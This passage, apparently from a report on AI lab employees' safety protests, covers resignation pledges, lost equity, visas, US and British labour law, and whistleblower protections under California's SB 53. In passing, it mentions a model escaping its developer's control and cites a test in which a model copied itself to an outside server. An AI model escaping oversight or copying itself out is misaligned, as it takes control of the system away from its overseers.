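OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the promises they had already made. Kokotajlo was therefore entitled to keep his shares, but his refusal was still a real sacrifice because he had expected to lose them.

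There is no known public copy of OpenAI's current exit agreement. The best recent evidence is the case of Coxon, who criticised the company while he still owned some of its shares. There are no known reports that OpenAI tried to take them. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said it would not enforce those bans against people raising safety concerns.

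Promises like these are easier to rely on when they are in a contract. Employees would do well to read the terms of their share grants before signing a pledge. A lab might also offer departing staff extra money in return for silence. They could refuse, but someone who has just lost most of their income may find that hard.

### Work visas

For some researchers, the greatest risk is losing the right to stay in the United States. Many foreign staff at American labs hold an H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that requires a sponsoring employer. Whether they resign or the lab dismisses them, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, switch to another visa or leave the country. Losing the job can also set back an application for permanent residence that the employer was sponsoring.

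About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere, by one widely used estimate. That is at best a rough upper limit on the share who could lose their visas by quitting, since some have become citizens or permanent residents. Quitting also puts visas at risk in Britain, which matters for the DeepMind campaign in London. After an employer reports that a sponsored worker has left, the Home Office normally shortens the person's visa to 60 days.

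In the worked example, a dismissed researcher takes four months to find a job. On an H-1B, she would have to leave the country after about two months unless she could switch to another visa. If she resigned with two months' notice, she would have about four months in total to search. Refusing work or signing a statement doesn't trigger the two-month limit unless the lab dismisses her. Approved leave is usually safer than quitting because she remains employed, though she should check with an immigration lawyer before stopping work for several months.

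The proposal for a union-like agreement suggests that non-profits could sponsor visas for people who resign, and that grant-makers could pay the legal bills. Universities and certain research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, but an ordinary campaign group wouldn't be, so the advantage the proposal claims for non-profits applies only to some of them. The exemption also matters less for employees already counted towards the limit, because they can usually change employers without being counted again.

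Finding enough genuine jobs would be harder. A sponsor can't put people on a payroll just to keep them in the country. Fifty researchers on $200,000 each would cost a non-profit $10 million a year in salaries alone, and it would have to hire them within weeks. The author worries that the commitment could ruin the non-profit, and that officials might distrust a non-profit created in advance to hire whoever quits.

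Sponsorship could still work for a smaller group. Several universities and safety institutes might each promise to consider a few people for positions they already want to fill, and begin the paperwork before the pledge is triggered. A pledge could also let visa holders sign a public statement while colleagues with secure residence resign or refuse work.

### Careers after a protest

Leaving a frontier lab doesn't have to end a career. Investors were showing heavy interest in Ho's company when it was a day old and had no name, though he is not known to have left in protest. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to Kabir, a researcher left Meta in September 2026, a year after the company reportedly recruited them with a package worth more than $1 billion.

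Unusually prominent people can start companies or research groups after they resign, but hundreds of engineers resigning together couldn't all do that. An engineer who stays away from capability work for a year would also fall behind on methods that change every few months. Other labs might hesitate to hire someone who had promised to quit if a condition was met, even if they admired the reason.

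The penalties for refusing work can be harder to see. A manager may leave the employee out of important meetings or promote someone else without mentioning the refusal. People who sign a statement probably face the least career risk when their own executives have signed it too. Signing a statement that accuses those executives of dishonesty would be riskier.

### Who could cover the losses?

Unions often keep a strike fund to support members who lose pay. A hardship fund for lab employees could do the same, but it would need much less money to support people refusing work than people quitting. Suppose 100 signatories would each need $10,000 a month for six months after leaving the lab. If all of them resign, the fund pays 100 × $60,000 = $6 million. If all of them refuse a project and the lab dismisses 20, it pays $1.2 million.

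Neither sum replaces what they would have earned. Covering the full $750,000 loss for each of 100 leavers would cost $75 million, and critics would say the funder had bought their resignations. The fund might also pay people who were about to leave anyway. A fund limited to rent, family expenses and legal fees would be cheaper and easier to defend, and it would cover the costs most likely to stop someone without much savings from signing.

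After Kokotajlo left, one reader considered raising money to replace a substantial part of his lost equity and set a precedent. That might have been practical for one person with $2 million at stake, but replacing a whole team's equity would take a very rich donor.

One suggestion is that labs pay staff mainly in cash, or buy back the shares they already hold, so that employees would lose less if the company stopped capability work. This would make it easier for staff to support a pause, but it would not help someone who resigns, because cash pay stops too. It would also be expensive. OpenAI would have needed $6 billion in cash to replace its 2025 stock awards, at $1.5 million each for 4,000 people.

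Other proposals would limit employees' losses once a dispute begins. Employees could ask for shares to keep vesting during a strike or approved leave, or for guaranteed severance pay after a dismissal. In the worked example, vesting through the three months' leave would save the researcher $225,000 and reduce her certain loss to $75,000. A lab that expected to pause its own training might agree to this, and might also offer capability staff safety projects or long paid leave, because it would want them back afterwards. A lab determined to continue training would not have this reason to reduce the cost of protest.

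### What rehiring can restore

If the lab gives in and takes people back, an employee who refused work but kept their job has little to recover, except perhaps a missed promotion. Someone who took leave returns to their old salary but has lost three months' pay.

If a lab rehires someone who resigned, the new contract restores her salary from that day but doesn't cover the pay she missed. The lab can also grant her new shares, but if the share price has risen, a grant with the same dollar value as the one she lost will contain fewer shares. Suppose a researcher forfeited 20,000 unvested shares at $50 each. If the price is $100 when she returns, a new $1 million grant contains only 10,000 shares, while the shares she forfeited would have been worth $2 million. She may also have to start a new vesting schedule. Signatories could address this by demanding reinstatement with the original number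 of shares and vesting dates.

Rehiring may come too late for someone on a visa. If the lab files a new petition within the 60-day grace period, the employee can usually stay in the country. After that, they may have to apply from abroad, by which time their family has moved and their children have changed schools. Any public statement they made also stays on record after they are rehired.

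## Labour law on threatening to quit, striking and refusing tasks

Most employees at American AI labs have *at-will employment*, meaning the lab may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason at all. They may also quit whenever they like, and no US court will order them to keep working. Lawyers call a protest "unprotected" when the employer may dismiss people for joining it, even if the protest is legal.

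The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the law most likely to forbid such a dismissal. It covers most private companies, whether or not their staff have a union. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces it. Section 7 gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection".

Signatories should have little trouble showing that they acted in concert. The NLRB's *Morgan Corp. and Russell Paul Bannan* (2022) restates an old rule that one person acts in concert by trying to start or prepare for group action. An engineer who drafts a pledge and asks a colleague to sign it would probably qualify. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, a guide for workers, lists circulating a petition, refusing unsafe work together and going to the media about problems at work as examples. A safety pledge is more likely to lose legal protection because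 of its purpose.

### Protests about danger to the public

The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" is *Eastex v. NLRB*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a newsletter that criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union clause in the state constitution. The company argued that it had no control over either. The Court sided with the employees, because people may try to improve "their lot as employees" through politics as well as by bargaining with their boss. But it added that some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected.

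Later cases suggest that the law does not protect employees who speak out only about public safety. In 2004 the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had complained about the residents' welfare and not their own working conditions. In 2007, in a case about letters that school bus drivers had sent to a school committee about a bus company, it protected drivers who wrote about their pay and conditions, but not those who wrote only about children's safety.

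Employees who criticise their company's products may also lose legal protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute over renewing their union contract, handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, applied that precedent in April to Bobby Reed, whom the Texas electricity company Oncor had dismissed after he criticised its products at a legislative hearing. The NLRB had found that the Act protected his testimony. The court ruled for Oncor, holding that the NLRB had misapplied the test and lacked the evidence to support its conclusions.

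Labour law sometimes protects employees who act for people outside their own workforce. In *American Federation for Children, Inc. and Sarah Raybon* (2023), the NLRB protected an employee who had sought her colleagues' support for rehiring a former co-worker. Such rulings rest on the idea that workers who help others can expect help in return. That reasoning would cover an OpenAI researcher who supports dismissed staff at Anthropic, but it is hard to extend to employees acting for the public as a whole.

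A pledge that says "we will stop work unless the lab delays its next model" therefore has a weak claim to legal protection if its only reason is the risk of catastrophe. Signatories could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but *Eastex* protects efforts to improve their position as employees, and they would be killed as members of the public. There are no known rulings on such a protest at an AI lab, so the NLRB could still take a broader view.

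Signatories would be safer if they also made demands about their own work. They could ask for a right to decline certain projects, a promise not to punish internal critics or enough staff to finish safety tests without working all night. Researchers who object to automating AI research have an even more direct interest, since success could eliminate their own jobs. The connection to their work has to be genuine, though, because the lab's lawyers could compare what signatories told the NLRB with the pledge, the website and perhaps the signatories' messages.

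Employees could also lose legal protection if they demand a share of control over the company. In 1992 the NLRB refused to protect an employee who had urged that a staff share plan buy half of the parent company, because the proposal would have helped employees as owners and managers. A lab might argue that a demand for a veto over which models it trains is similar.

### Which researchers count as supervisors

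The Act protects professionals, including very highly paid ones, but not supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions. One of these powers is enough if the person uses independent judgment in exercising it for the employer, and a job title alone doesn't determine whether someone is a supervisor.

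In its leading decision, in 2006, the NLRB held that a person must spend a regular and substantial part of their time supervising to count as a supervisor, and said it had accepted as little as 10% to 15%. A research lead who spends four hours of a 40-hour week deciding which engineers will work on which projects might therefore be a supervisor, even if she writes code for the other 36. A lead who suggests experiments that the engineers are free to ignore, while a manager decides who does what, is probably an ordinary employee. A lead who directs others' work counts as a supervisor on that ground only if the lab holds her responsible for how well they do it.

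Courts also exclude *managerial employees*, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. A chief scientist who decides how much computing power each research programme gets would probably count as one, even if nobody reported to them.

The rule removes protection from many of the people whose departure would hurt a lab most. If 50 senior people sign and 30 of them are supervisors or managers, the lab could dismiss those 30 for signing without breaking Section 7. Organisers can't solve this by asking everyone to sign as an individual. They could invite supervisors to make a public statement while other staff take the action that relies on Section 7, but Section 7 doesn't protect supervisors for speaking out either.

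### Threatening to resign

The NLRB has protected joint threats to resign since at least the early 1950s. In *Morgan Corp.*, a construction company raised one truck driver's pay by $3 an hour in 2019. A more experienced colleague, whose recent raise was 50 cents, told a supervisor that he and two others were threatening to quit over it. A vice president complained of a "mutiny" and dismissed the driver who had revealed his raise.

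The NLRB called the three men's protest "indisputably protected". It held that the driver's dismissal was unlawful whether or not he had taken part, because the company dismissed him to suppress his colleagues' protest. A lab that dismissed one researcher to frighten the signatories of a protected pledge could lose its case for the same reason, even if that researcher had never signed.

An unconditional resignation is different. In April 1952 six office workers at a Los Angeles dock company signed a letter resigning from the 15th "in lieu of satisfactory cost of living increases". The company hired replacements and sent the workers away four days early, with pay to the 15th. Some then tried to return to work, but the company refused to take them back.

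The NLRB sided with the company in that case, *Crescent Wharf*. It held that quitting is unprotected whether people do it alone or together, because they are ending their employment instead of trying to improve it. A conditional threat to quit is protected because it pressures the employer to agree to something. The six had made no earlier demand and their letter contained no clear condition, so the NLRB read it as a decision to leave. It also held that the company could accept the resignations early and refuse to take the six back.

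The wording of a pledge could therefore decide a case. "We will give notice on 1 March unless the lab restores its safety review" is a conditional threat, although the demand must still concern the signatories as employees. "We resign from 1 March because the lab ended its safety review" is a resignation like the one in *Crescent Wharf*. Spoken remarks can also make a strike look like a resignation. In a 2001 dispute before the NLRB, a worker wrote in a letter that he was going on strike, but he had also told his employer "I'm gone" and that it had been nice working there. The employer thought he had resigned until he corrected it.

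A pledge that depends only on the number of signatures, such as "I will leave if 300 colleagues sign", may not be a conditional threat in this sense, because the employer has no demand to accept. The walk-away pledge has this form. Its organisers could add a demand to the lab, which would also give management a way to end the dispute.

The strongest official argument for a right to carry out the threat came from Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel, who chooses which cases to prosecute. Her 2023 memo GC 23-08, *Non-Compete Agreements that Violate the National Labor Relations Act*, was mainly about agreements that stop former employees from working for a rival. Abruzzo argued that these agreements discourage threats to quit, because employees with no other job to go to expect the employer to ignore such threats. Signatories who promise to stay out of capability work impose a similar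 restriction on themselves.

Abruzzo admitted that NLRB decisions did not clearly recognise a right to resign together. She thought other parts of the law implied this right, since employees may threaten to quit and may look for better jobs as a group, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, protects their freedom to change employers. She said she would ask the NLRB to overrule *Crescent Wharf* and similar decisions, or to limit them to their facts.

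Her successor, acting general counsel William Cowen, withdrew the memo and more than a dozen others on 14 February 2025 (MacDonald and Carter, 2025, *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda*). He said the backlog of cases was "no longer sustainable", according to the NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*. A general counsel's memo is guidance for the agency's staff and can't change the law, so the withdrawal did not affect *Morgan Corp.* or *Crescent Wharf*. Signatories can rely on *Morgan Corp.* if their demand qualifies, but should expect a lab to rely on *Crescent Wharf* once they have left.

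Losing protection matters a great deal to people who hope the lab will give in and take them back, because a lab that wins the dispute can refuse to rehire them, though it matters less to someone who has resigned for good.

### Stopping all work

In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who had left a bitterly cold workshop after its furnace failed. Englert notes in *Group Employee Walkout Is Protected Concerted Activity Under the NLRA* that they had not first given the company a chance to fix the problem. They also had no union, so lab employees without one could strike over their working conditions too. But they would face the same problem of purpose if they struck only to protect the public.

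A lab can't lawfully dismiss people for a protected strike, but it can hire replacements. The Supreme Court said in *Mackay Radio* (1938) that an employer may keep the replacements when an ordinary strike over pay or conditions ends. The strikers remain employees, and the employer must offer them suitable jobs as vacancies arise.

Suppose 100 researchers strike, the lab permanently replaces 30 of them, and the strikers then offer to return without conditions. The lab must take back 70 and put the other 30 on a list for future vacancies. If the replacements stay for years, being on that list may help very little. If the researchers had instead struck over the lab's violation of labour law, such as dismissing an organiser of a protected pledge, the lab could not permanently replace any of them.

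Researchers with scarce skills are hard to replace, so they have more practical security than the rule suggests. Their scarcity also tempts them to walk out when it would do the most damage, and they can lose legal protection by doing so. An NLRB decision cites two cases in which courts refused to protect restaurant staff who had walked out suddenly, in one case at the height of the dinner rush. In *Glacier Northwest* (2023), the Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union whose drivers had begun a strike with wet concrete in their trucks, because they had not taken reasonable precautions against foreseeable and imminent damage.

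Engineers running a large training job could learn from the truck drivers by saving the model's progress and handing over control of the computers before they leave. The lab would still lose their labour, but would find it harder to accuse them of destroying months of work.

### Refusing some tasks and doing the rest

When employees keep working but refuse selected tasks, the NLRB calls it a *partial strike* and generally allows the employer to dismiss them, even if a full strike for the same reason would have been lawful.

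One early case looks much like a pledge to refuse a named project. In the 1940s, employees of the retailer Montgomery Ward kept doing their other work but refused to process orders from another of its plants, where workers were on strike. A federal appeals court ruled in 1946 that they were free to strike but could not stay at work for pay while choosing which tasks to do.

The NLRB applied similar reasoning in *Elk Lumber* (1950) to workers who loaded railway cars more slowly after their pay changed. Researchers who secretly withheld their best ideas from a lab would be in a similar position. In 1999 the NLRB held that teaching assistants at Yale had engaged in a partial strike by withholding students' grades while continuing their other work. Grading was a small part of the job, but the university needed the grades, just as a lab may need a few engineers to approve a training run.

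The rule exists because both sides lose something in a strike. Strikers lose their pay, and the employer can replace them. An employee who refuses one project keeps their pay and position, so the employer bears most of the loss. The rule doesn't depend on how reasonable the refusal is, though its rationale may not hold for a lab that could easily give the employee other work.

Oddly, this means that twelve engineers who refuse to work on the next model but keep repairing security flaws may have less protection than twelve who walk out and leave the flaws unrepaired. If their demand qualified under Section 7, the first group could turn its refusal into a full strike by stopping all work and giving up pay until they returned. Repeated short strikes would be risky because the NLRB may treat a plan to hold them as another way for employees to work on their own terms.

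The boundary is not always clear. The NLRB has treated a single group refusal to work overtime as a short strike, since employees who go home lose the pay for those hours. Threatening a partial strike is also different from carrying one out. In one case, the NLRB rejected a building company's argument that its carpenters had lost protection by threatening to slow down. A group that had only signed a pledge to refuse work would have a better case than one that had begun refusing, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on that.

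### What the GE Appliances ruling decided

LaDonna Dawson, a new factory worker at GE Appliances in Kentucky, objected to compulsory overtime and asked whether the company had given proper notice. The company dismissed her the next day for arguing and disrupting work. The May 2026 ruling in her case was decided on grounds other than the partial-strike rule, though the case might resemble an example of it.

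The main question in the NLRB's *GE Appliances, a Haier Company and LaDonna S. Dawson* (2026) was whether Dawson had been enforcing a union contract. An employee who does so alone can still be acting in concert, because the contract belongs to the whole workforce. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, says the rule protects an "honest and reasonable" claim to a contractual right even if the employee is mistaken.

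Dawson failed that test. She had received the overtime notice, and union representatives and managers had told her that it followed the contract. The judge found no reasonable basis for her belief and no sign that the company had punished her for seeking the union's help, and the NLRB adopted the judge's decision. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent. Bloomberg Law's *GE Appliances Legally Terminated Worker Opposing OT, NLRB Rules* (2026) reports that Dawson represented herself and that the NLRB's own lawyers did not appeal.

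The rule behind the case could still help lab employees who win a union contract. If the contract gave each of them a right to refuse military projects, which DeepMind's London staff have asked for, an American researcher who honestly and reasonably invoked that right would have far more protection than one who refused on conscience alone. Without such a contract, the same refusal could count as an ordinary partial strike.

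### Dangerous and unlawful work

Under Section 502 of the labour statutes, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not considered to be on strike, so their employer can't permanently replace them as it could ordinary strikers. The Supreme Court held in 1974, in a dispute over mine safety, that objective evidence must support the employees' belief that conditions are abnormally dangerous.

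Laboratory staff facing a toxic gas leak could use this rule. AI researchers who fear what a model might do next year would struggle to use it, because the danger would come from the product and threaten people everywhere. The rule might apply if an AI lab told employees to test robots that had already injured colleagues. The employees would also need to leave the dangerous work, since the section refers to "quitting" labour, not choosing tasks.

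California has a more useful exception for refusing to break the law. Since *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), employees there have been able to sue an employer that dismisses them for refusing to commit a crime. The employee in that case said he had refused to help fix petrol prices. A state statute also forbids retaliation against employees who refuse to take part in activity that would violate a law or regulation. It covers supervisors and protects employees who refuse alone, whether or not they are acting for "mutual aid".

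A researcher can refuse a manager's order to remove alarming test results from a report that the law requires the lab to publish truthfully, and keep doing the rest of her work. She has no similar protection if she refuses to train a more powerful model merely because she thinks it is dangerous, since training it is generally legal.

California courts have required employees who refuse an order to show that following it would have broken the law. An employee who honestly but mistakenly believed the order was illegal may not be protected. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, creates more duties that a lab might order someone to violate, so employees drafting a pledge could list refusals based on those duties and get a lawyer's opinion on each.

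### What a dismissed employee can win, and how soon

An employee who is dismissed for activity protected by Section 7 must file a charge with the NLRB within six months of being dismissed; she can't go directly to court. The general counsel's staff decide whether to prosecute. If they do, they must prove that the protected activity was a motive for the dismissal. The employer can still win by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway.

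The D.C. Circuit's *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026) shows how slowly labour cases can move. In February 2022 Christopher Bendel, a software engineer, started a spreadsheet in which colleagues could share their salaries. About 25 others filled it in. The company dismissed him within about seventy minutes of its managers finding the spreadsheet. The next day, after reading their chat messages, it dismissed three colleagues who had helped him.

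The NLRB ruled for all four in November 2024. In May 2026 the court upheld the ruling for Bendel but sent the other three cases back. The original complaint was about the spreadsheet, but the NLRB also relied on the three engineers' chats about "workplace conditions" in general. The court held that the company had not had a fair chance to answer that broader claim.

The company said some of those chats showed that the three were about to quit and had made a "pact" to take another developer with them. OnLabor's *The Boss Has Entered the Chat* notes that the NLRB had rejected the idea that employees lose protection by being "disgruntled and job-hunting". But the D.C. Circuit thought that evidence of the plans to quit might give the company a significant defence. If employees organising a pledge discuss a conditional threat to quit on the lab's own chat system, they may give the lab evidence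 that they had already decided to leave.

The D.C. Circuit ordered the company to offer Bendel his old job within 14 days, pay his lost earnings with interest, remove the dismissal from his file and display a notice about its violation for 60 days. The company also had to cover other losses caused by the dismissal, such as the expense of looking for work. Appeals courts disagree about whether the NLRB may order payment for these other losses. OnLabor's *May 27, 2026* (2026) counts three courts against and one in favour. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the question because the company had not raised it properly.

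All four engineers had found other jobs by the time the NLRB ruled. The NLRB's public case record, *Vermont Information Processing, Inc. (VIP)*, still listed the case as open in November 2026, and the parties were filing new arguments more than four and a half years after the dismissals. A frontier lab could release several generations of models in that time.

For a highly paid researcher, the lost earnings could be large. Take the earlier example of someone on $100,000 a month who spends four months looking for work and then earns $25,000 a month. If she won after four years, and the NLRB counted her lost shares as earnings, the lab would owe her

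48 × $100,000 − 44 × $25,000 = $3.7 million,

before interest. But dismissed employees must make a reasonable effort to find similar work. If the NLRB decided that she could have earned her old pay at a rival lab after four months, the award might fall to $400,000. Her promise to stay out of capability work could therefore reduce what she recovers. The NLRB can't add a fine, so a rich lab might regard even the larger sum as an acceptable price for getting rid of an organiser.

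The NLRB has had trouble keeping up with its work. For eleven months in 2025, it had too few members to decide cases, according to Labor Relations Update (2026). The NLRB announced on 7 January that it could decide them again, in *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB’s Cemex Decision, and Other Key Labor Developments* (2026) explains that anyone who files a charge must now submit initial evidence within two weeks, then wait for an investigator with time to take the case. Signatories would therefore do well to collect their contracts, pay records and performance reviews before the pledge is triggered, without taking confidential documents.

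The law may also change. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member of the NLRB. Jackson Lewis (2026) says this makes it easier for the board to reconsider Biden-era decisions, including those on concerted activity. The protection for threats to quit is probably safer than most, because it is more than seventy years old and a Republican member joined the *Morgan Corp.* decision.

### British rules

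Britain has no at-will employment. Once employees, including managers, have worked somewhere for two years, their employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss them. That period falls to six months in January 2027. Employees who strike get stronger protection if a union organises the strike properly.

The union must hold a postal or other approved ballot, win a majority and give the employer notice. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cut that notice from 14 days to 10 and made a successful ballot valid for 12 months instead of six. It also lets ministers set a date for ending the rule that at least half of those balloted must vote. A union can hold a strike ballot even if the employer has not recognised the union.

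The 2025 Act also extended strikers' special protection against dismissal, which used to end after 12 weeks in most cases. It is now unfair for an employer to dismiss someone for taking part in a properly organised strike, however long the strike lasts. That would matter to researchers trying to delay a model for months, although their employer could still stop their pay.

Refusing selected tasks is much safer in Britain than in the United States, because a union can ballot its members on "action short of a strike". Employees can still lose all their pay for the period if their employer warns them in advance that it will not accept partial work, as Google could warn its researchers. A London council gave this warning to an officer who refused for several weeks to answer questions from councillors but did the rest of his job. In 1989 the Court of Appeal ruled that the council owed him nothing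 for the whole period, although he later needed only about three hours to deal with the questions.

A British union also needs a *trade dispute*, which must be mainly about matters such as pay, duties or working conditions. In 1977 technicians threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal held this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it might have become one if the staff had demanded a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts.

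DeepMind staff who ask for a right to refuse work are making roughly that kind of demand. This is safer than simply demanding that Google cancel a military contract, but a judge in a later case warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by asking for a term about it in employment contracts. Staff would have to show that they really wanted to change their own duties.

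British law also makes a pledge across several labs difficult. Workers may strike only over a dispute with their own employer, so DeepMind's London staff could not lawfully strike just to support people at OpenAI. They would need a dispute with DeepMind and their own ballot, although two unions could time their strikes to coincide.

### Pledges across companies, and executives who sign

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a pledge to stop work at every frontier lab might look like such an agreement. US law exempts workers who act together in their own interests, even across rival companies. This exemption probably covers a pledge that only employees write and sign and that concerns their own work.

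A political motive doesn't necessarily end that protection. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to load cargo bound for the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the refusal was still part of a "labor dispute", so the law that limits court orders against strikes applied. That law also helps to define the antitrust exemption. In another case that year, the Court held that the boycott broke a separate ban on unions pressuring neutral companies, so a union organising a pledge would need advice about both laws.

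The exemption weakens if companies join in. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that an electricians' union had lost it by working with manufacturers and contractors to keep competitors out of New York. If the chief executives of three labs signed the same pledge and then halted training, a regulator or customer could argue that the companies had agreed to restrict output. Executives who want a joint pause would be safer asking the government to authorise one.

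Executives also owe their company a duty of loyalty. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court ruled against a publishing company's president who had secretly helped a competitor recruit his staff before he left. An executive who organised a mass resignation while assuring the board that nobody was leaving could face a similar claim, even if the executive had no new job lined up.

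An executive can argue openly for stopping a project, and may resign if the board disagrees. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people the company affects alongside shareholders' profits. This gives directors more room to support a pause, but it doesn't let an officer promise outsiders that they will obstruct the board's decisions while staying in the job. An executive's version of the pledge should therefore say that they will resign before obstructing the board.

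## Confidentiality and whistleblower law on disclosure

An employee who publishes a lab's secrets risks dismissal and a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws can protect her from both, but most cover only reports to particular people, usually managers and government officials. They may not protect her if she gives the same information to a newspaper.

### What employees have promised to keep secret

New staff at a frontier lab normally sign a confidentiality agreement, promising not to share what they learn at work unless the company has made it public. The agreement can cover test results, launch dates and what an executive said in a meeting, and it usually still applies after an employee leaves. If an employee breaks it, the lab can dismiss her, sue her for its losses and ask a judge to order her to stop disclosing information.

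Trade secret law adds a separate risk. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A new training method easily qualifies. It is less clear that a skipped safety test does, since keeping it secret mainly saves the lab from embarrassment. A court can make someone who reveals a trade secret pay for the lab's losses, plus up to twice that amount if she acted wilfully and maliciously. Prosecution is less likely, because the main federal crime requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person who only wants to warn the public wouldn't normally intend that.

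Departing staff may also have promised not to criticise the company, as OpenAI's exit agreements required until 2024.

Stating an opinion based on public facts does not break a promise of confidentiality. A private employer in much of the United States can still fire someone for it, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which would probably protect someone who signed a petition to the government, such as "Pacing the Frontier".

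### Federal protection for confidential reports

Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from federal and state trade secret claims when they report suspected lawbreaking. They must disclose the information in confidence, to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, and solely to report or investigate the suspected violation. The immunity doesn't expressly cover breach of contract, though courts have often refused to enforce contracts that would stop people from reporting crimes. It also doesn't excuse anyone for breaking into files.

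For many AI researchers, the biggest limit is that this immunity covers only reports of a "suspected violation of law". A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but legal isn't protected by it, even if she tells only the government.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

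A company could violate securities law by lying to investors about a model's safety, though not merely by having an unsafe model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

Even that law, passed after the Enron scandal, doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Boeing fired two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them because Congress had listed who could receive protected disclosures and hadn't included journalists.

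### Who can report what under SB 53

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal, so the law did not cover reports about it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, partly fixed this by giving labs new legal duties, whose violation employees can report, and by protecting some employees who report dangers that break no law.

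The new duties apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. Any employee can report a violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that staff can now tell the authorities when their employer's public statements about safety are misleading.

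Only a *covered employee* can report a danger that breaks no law. The term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One example of such an incident is a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. Someone who guards the lab's computers against theft might, because stolen model weights can also lead to a critical safety incident. An engineer who only makes training faster probably doesn't. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are likely covered, but that courts may have to settle the question. The law doesn't cover contractors.

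The danger must also come from a *catastrophic risk*. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
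- escaping the control of its developer or user

A risk of exactly 50 deaths doesn't meet the law's definition. Neither does a risk that a model will contribute to hundreds of separate suicides, because they wouldn't be a single incident. A model's attack on a power grid may also fall outside the definition if a criminal directs it, however many people it harms. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an employee worried about military use may have nothing to report.

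Many proposed pledges are based on the fear that labs will build something they can't control, which fits the last item on the list. But the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". A test in which a model copied itself to an outside server is much better evidence of such a danger than a general belief that superintelligence would be deadly. The law sets no minimum probability, so nobody yet knows how a court would treat a 1% chance of a million deaths.

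### Whom they can tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The bill doesn't specify which Attorney General, but it's probably California's, because the bill elsewhere requires the same official to report to the state's legislature and governor. It's less clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority".

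A post on a public website isn't addressed to any of these people, and an employee doesn't gain protection just because an official might read it. She may have the same evidence and reasonable belief as someone who writes to the Attorney General, but SB 53 doesn't stop the lab from firing her for the post or enforcing her confidentiality agreement.

The difference has a practical reason. If a report explains how a model helped design a virus, the Attorney General can investigate without sharing the method with anyone else, while posting the report on a website would also give the method to rival labs and terrorists. Covered employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and public safety before passing them to other agencies.

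Large developers must also have an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The lab must send the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director the report accuses.

An anonymous report may still reveal who wrote it. If 40 people can use the channel and only three of them saw a particular test, a report about that test almost identifies its author. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report. It also found that an employee needs only "good faith" to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she reports if she later sues for retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still lose her case.

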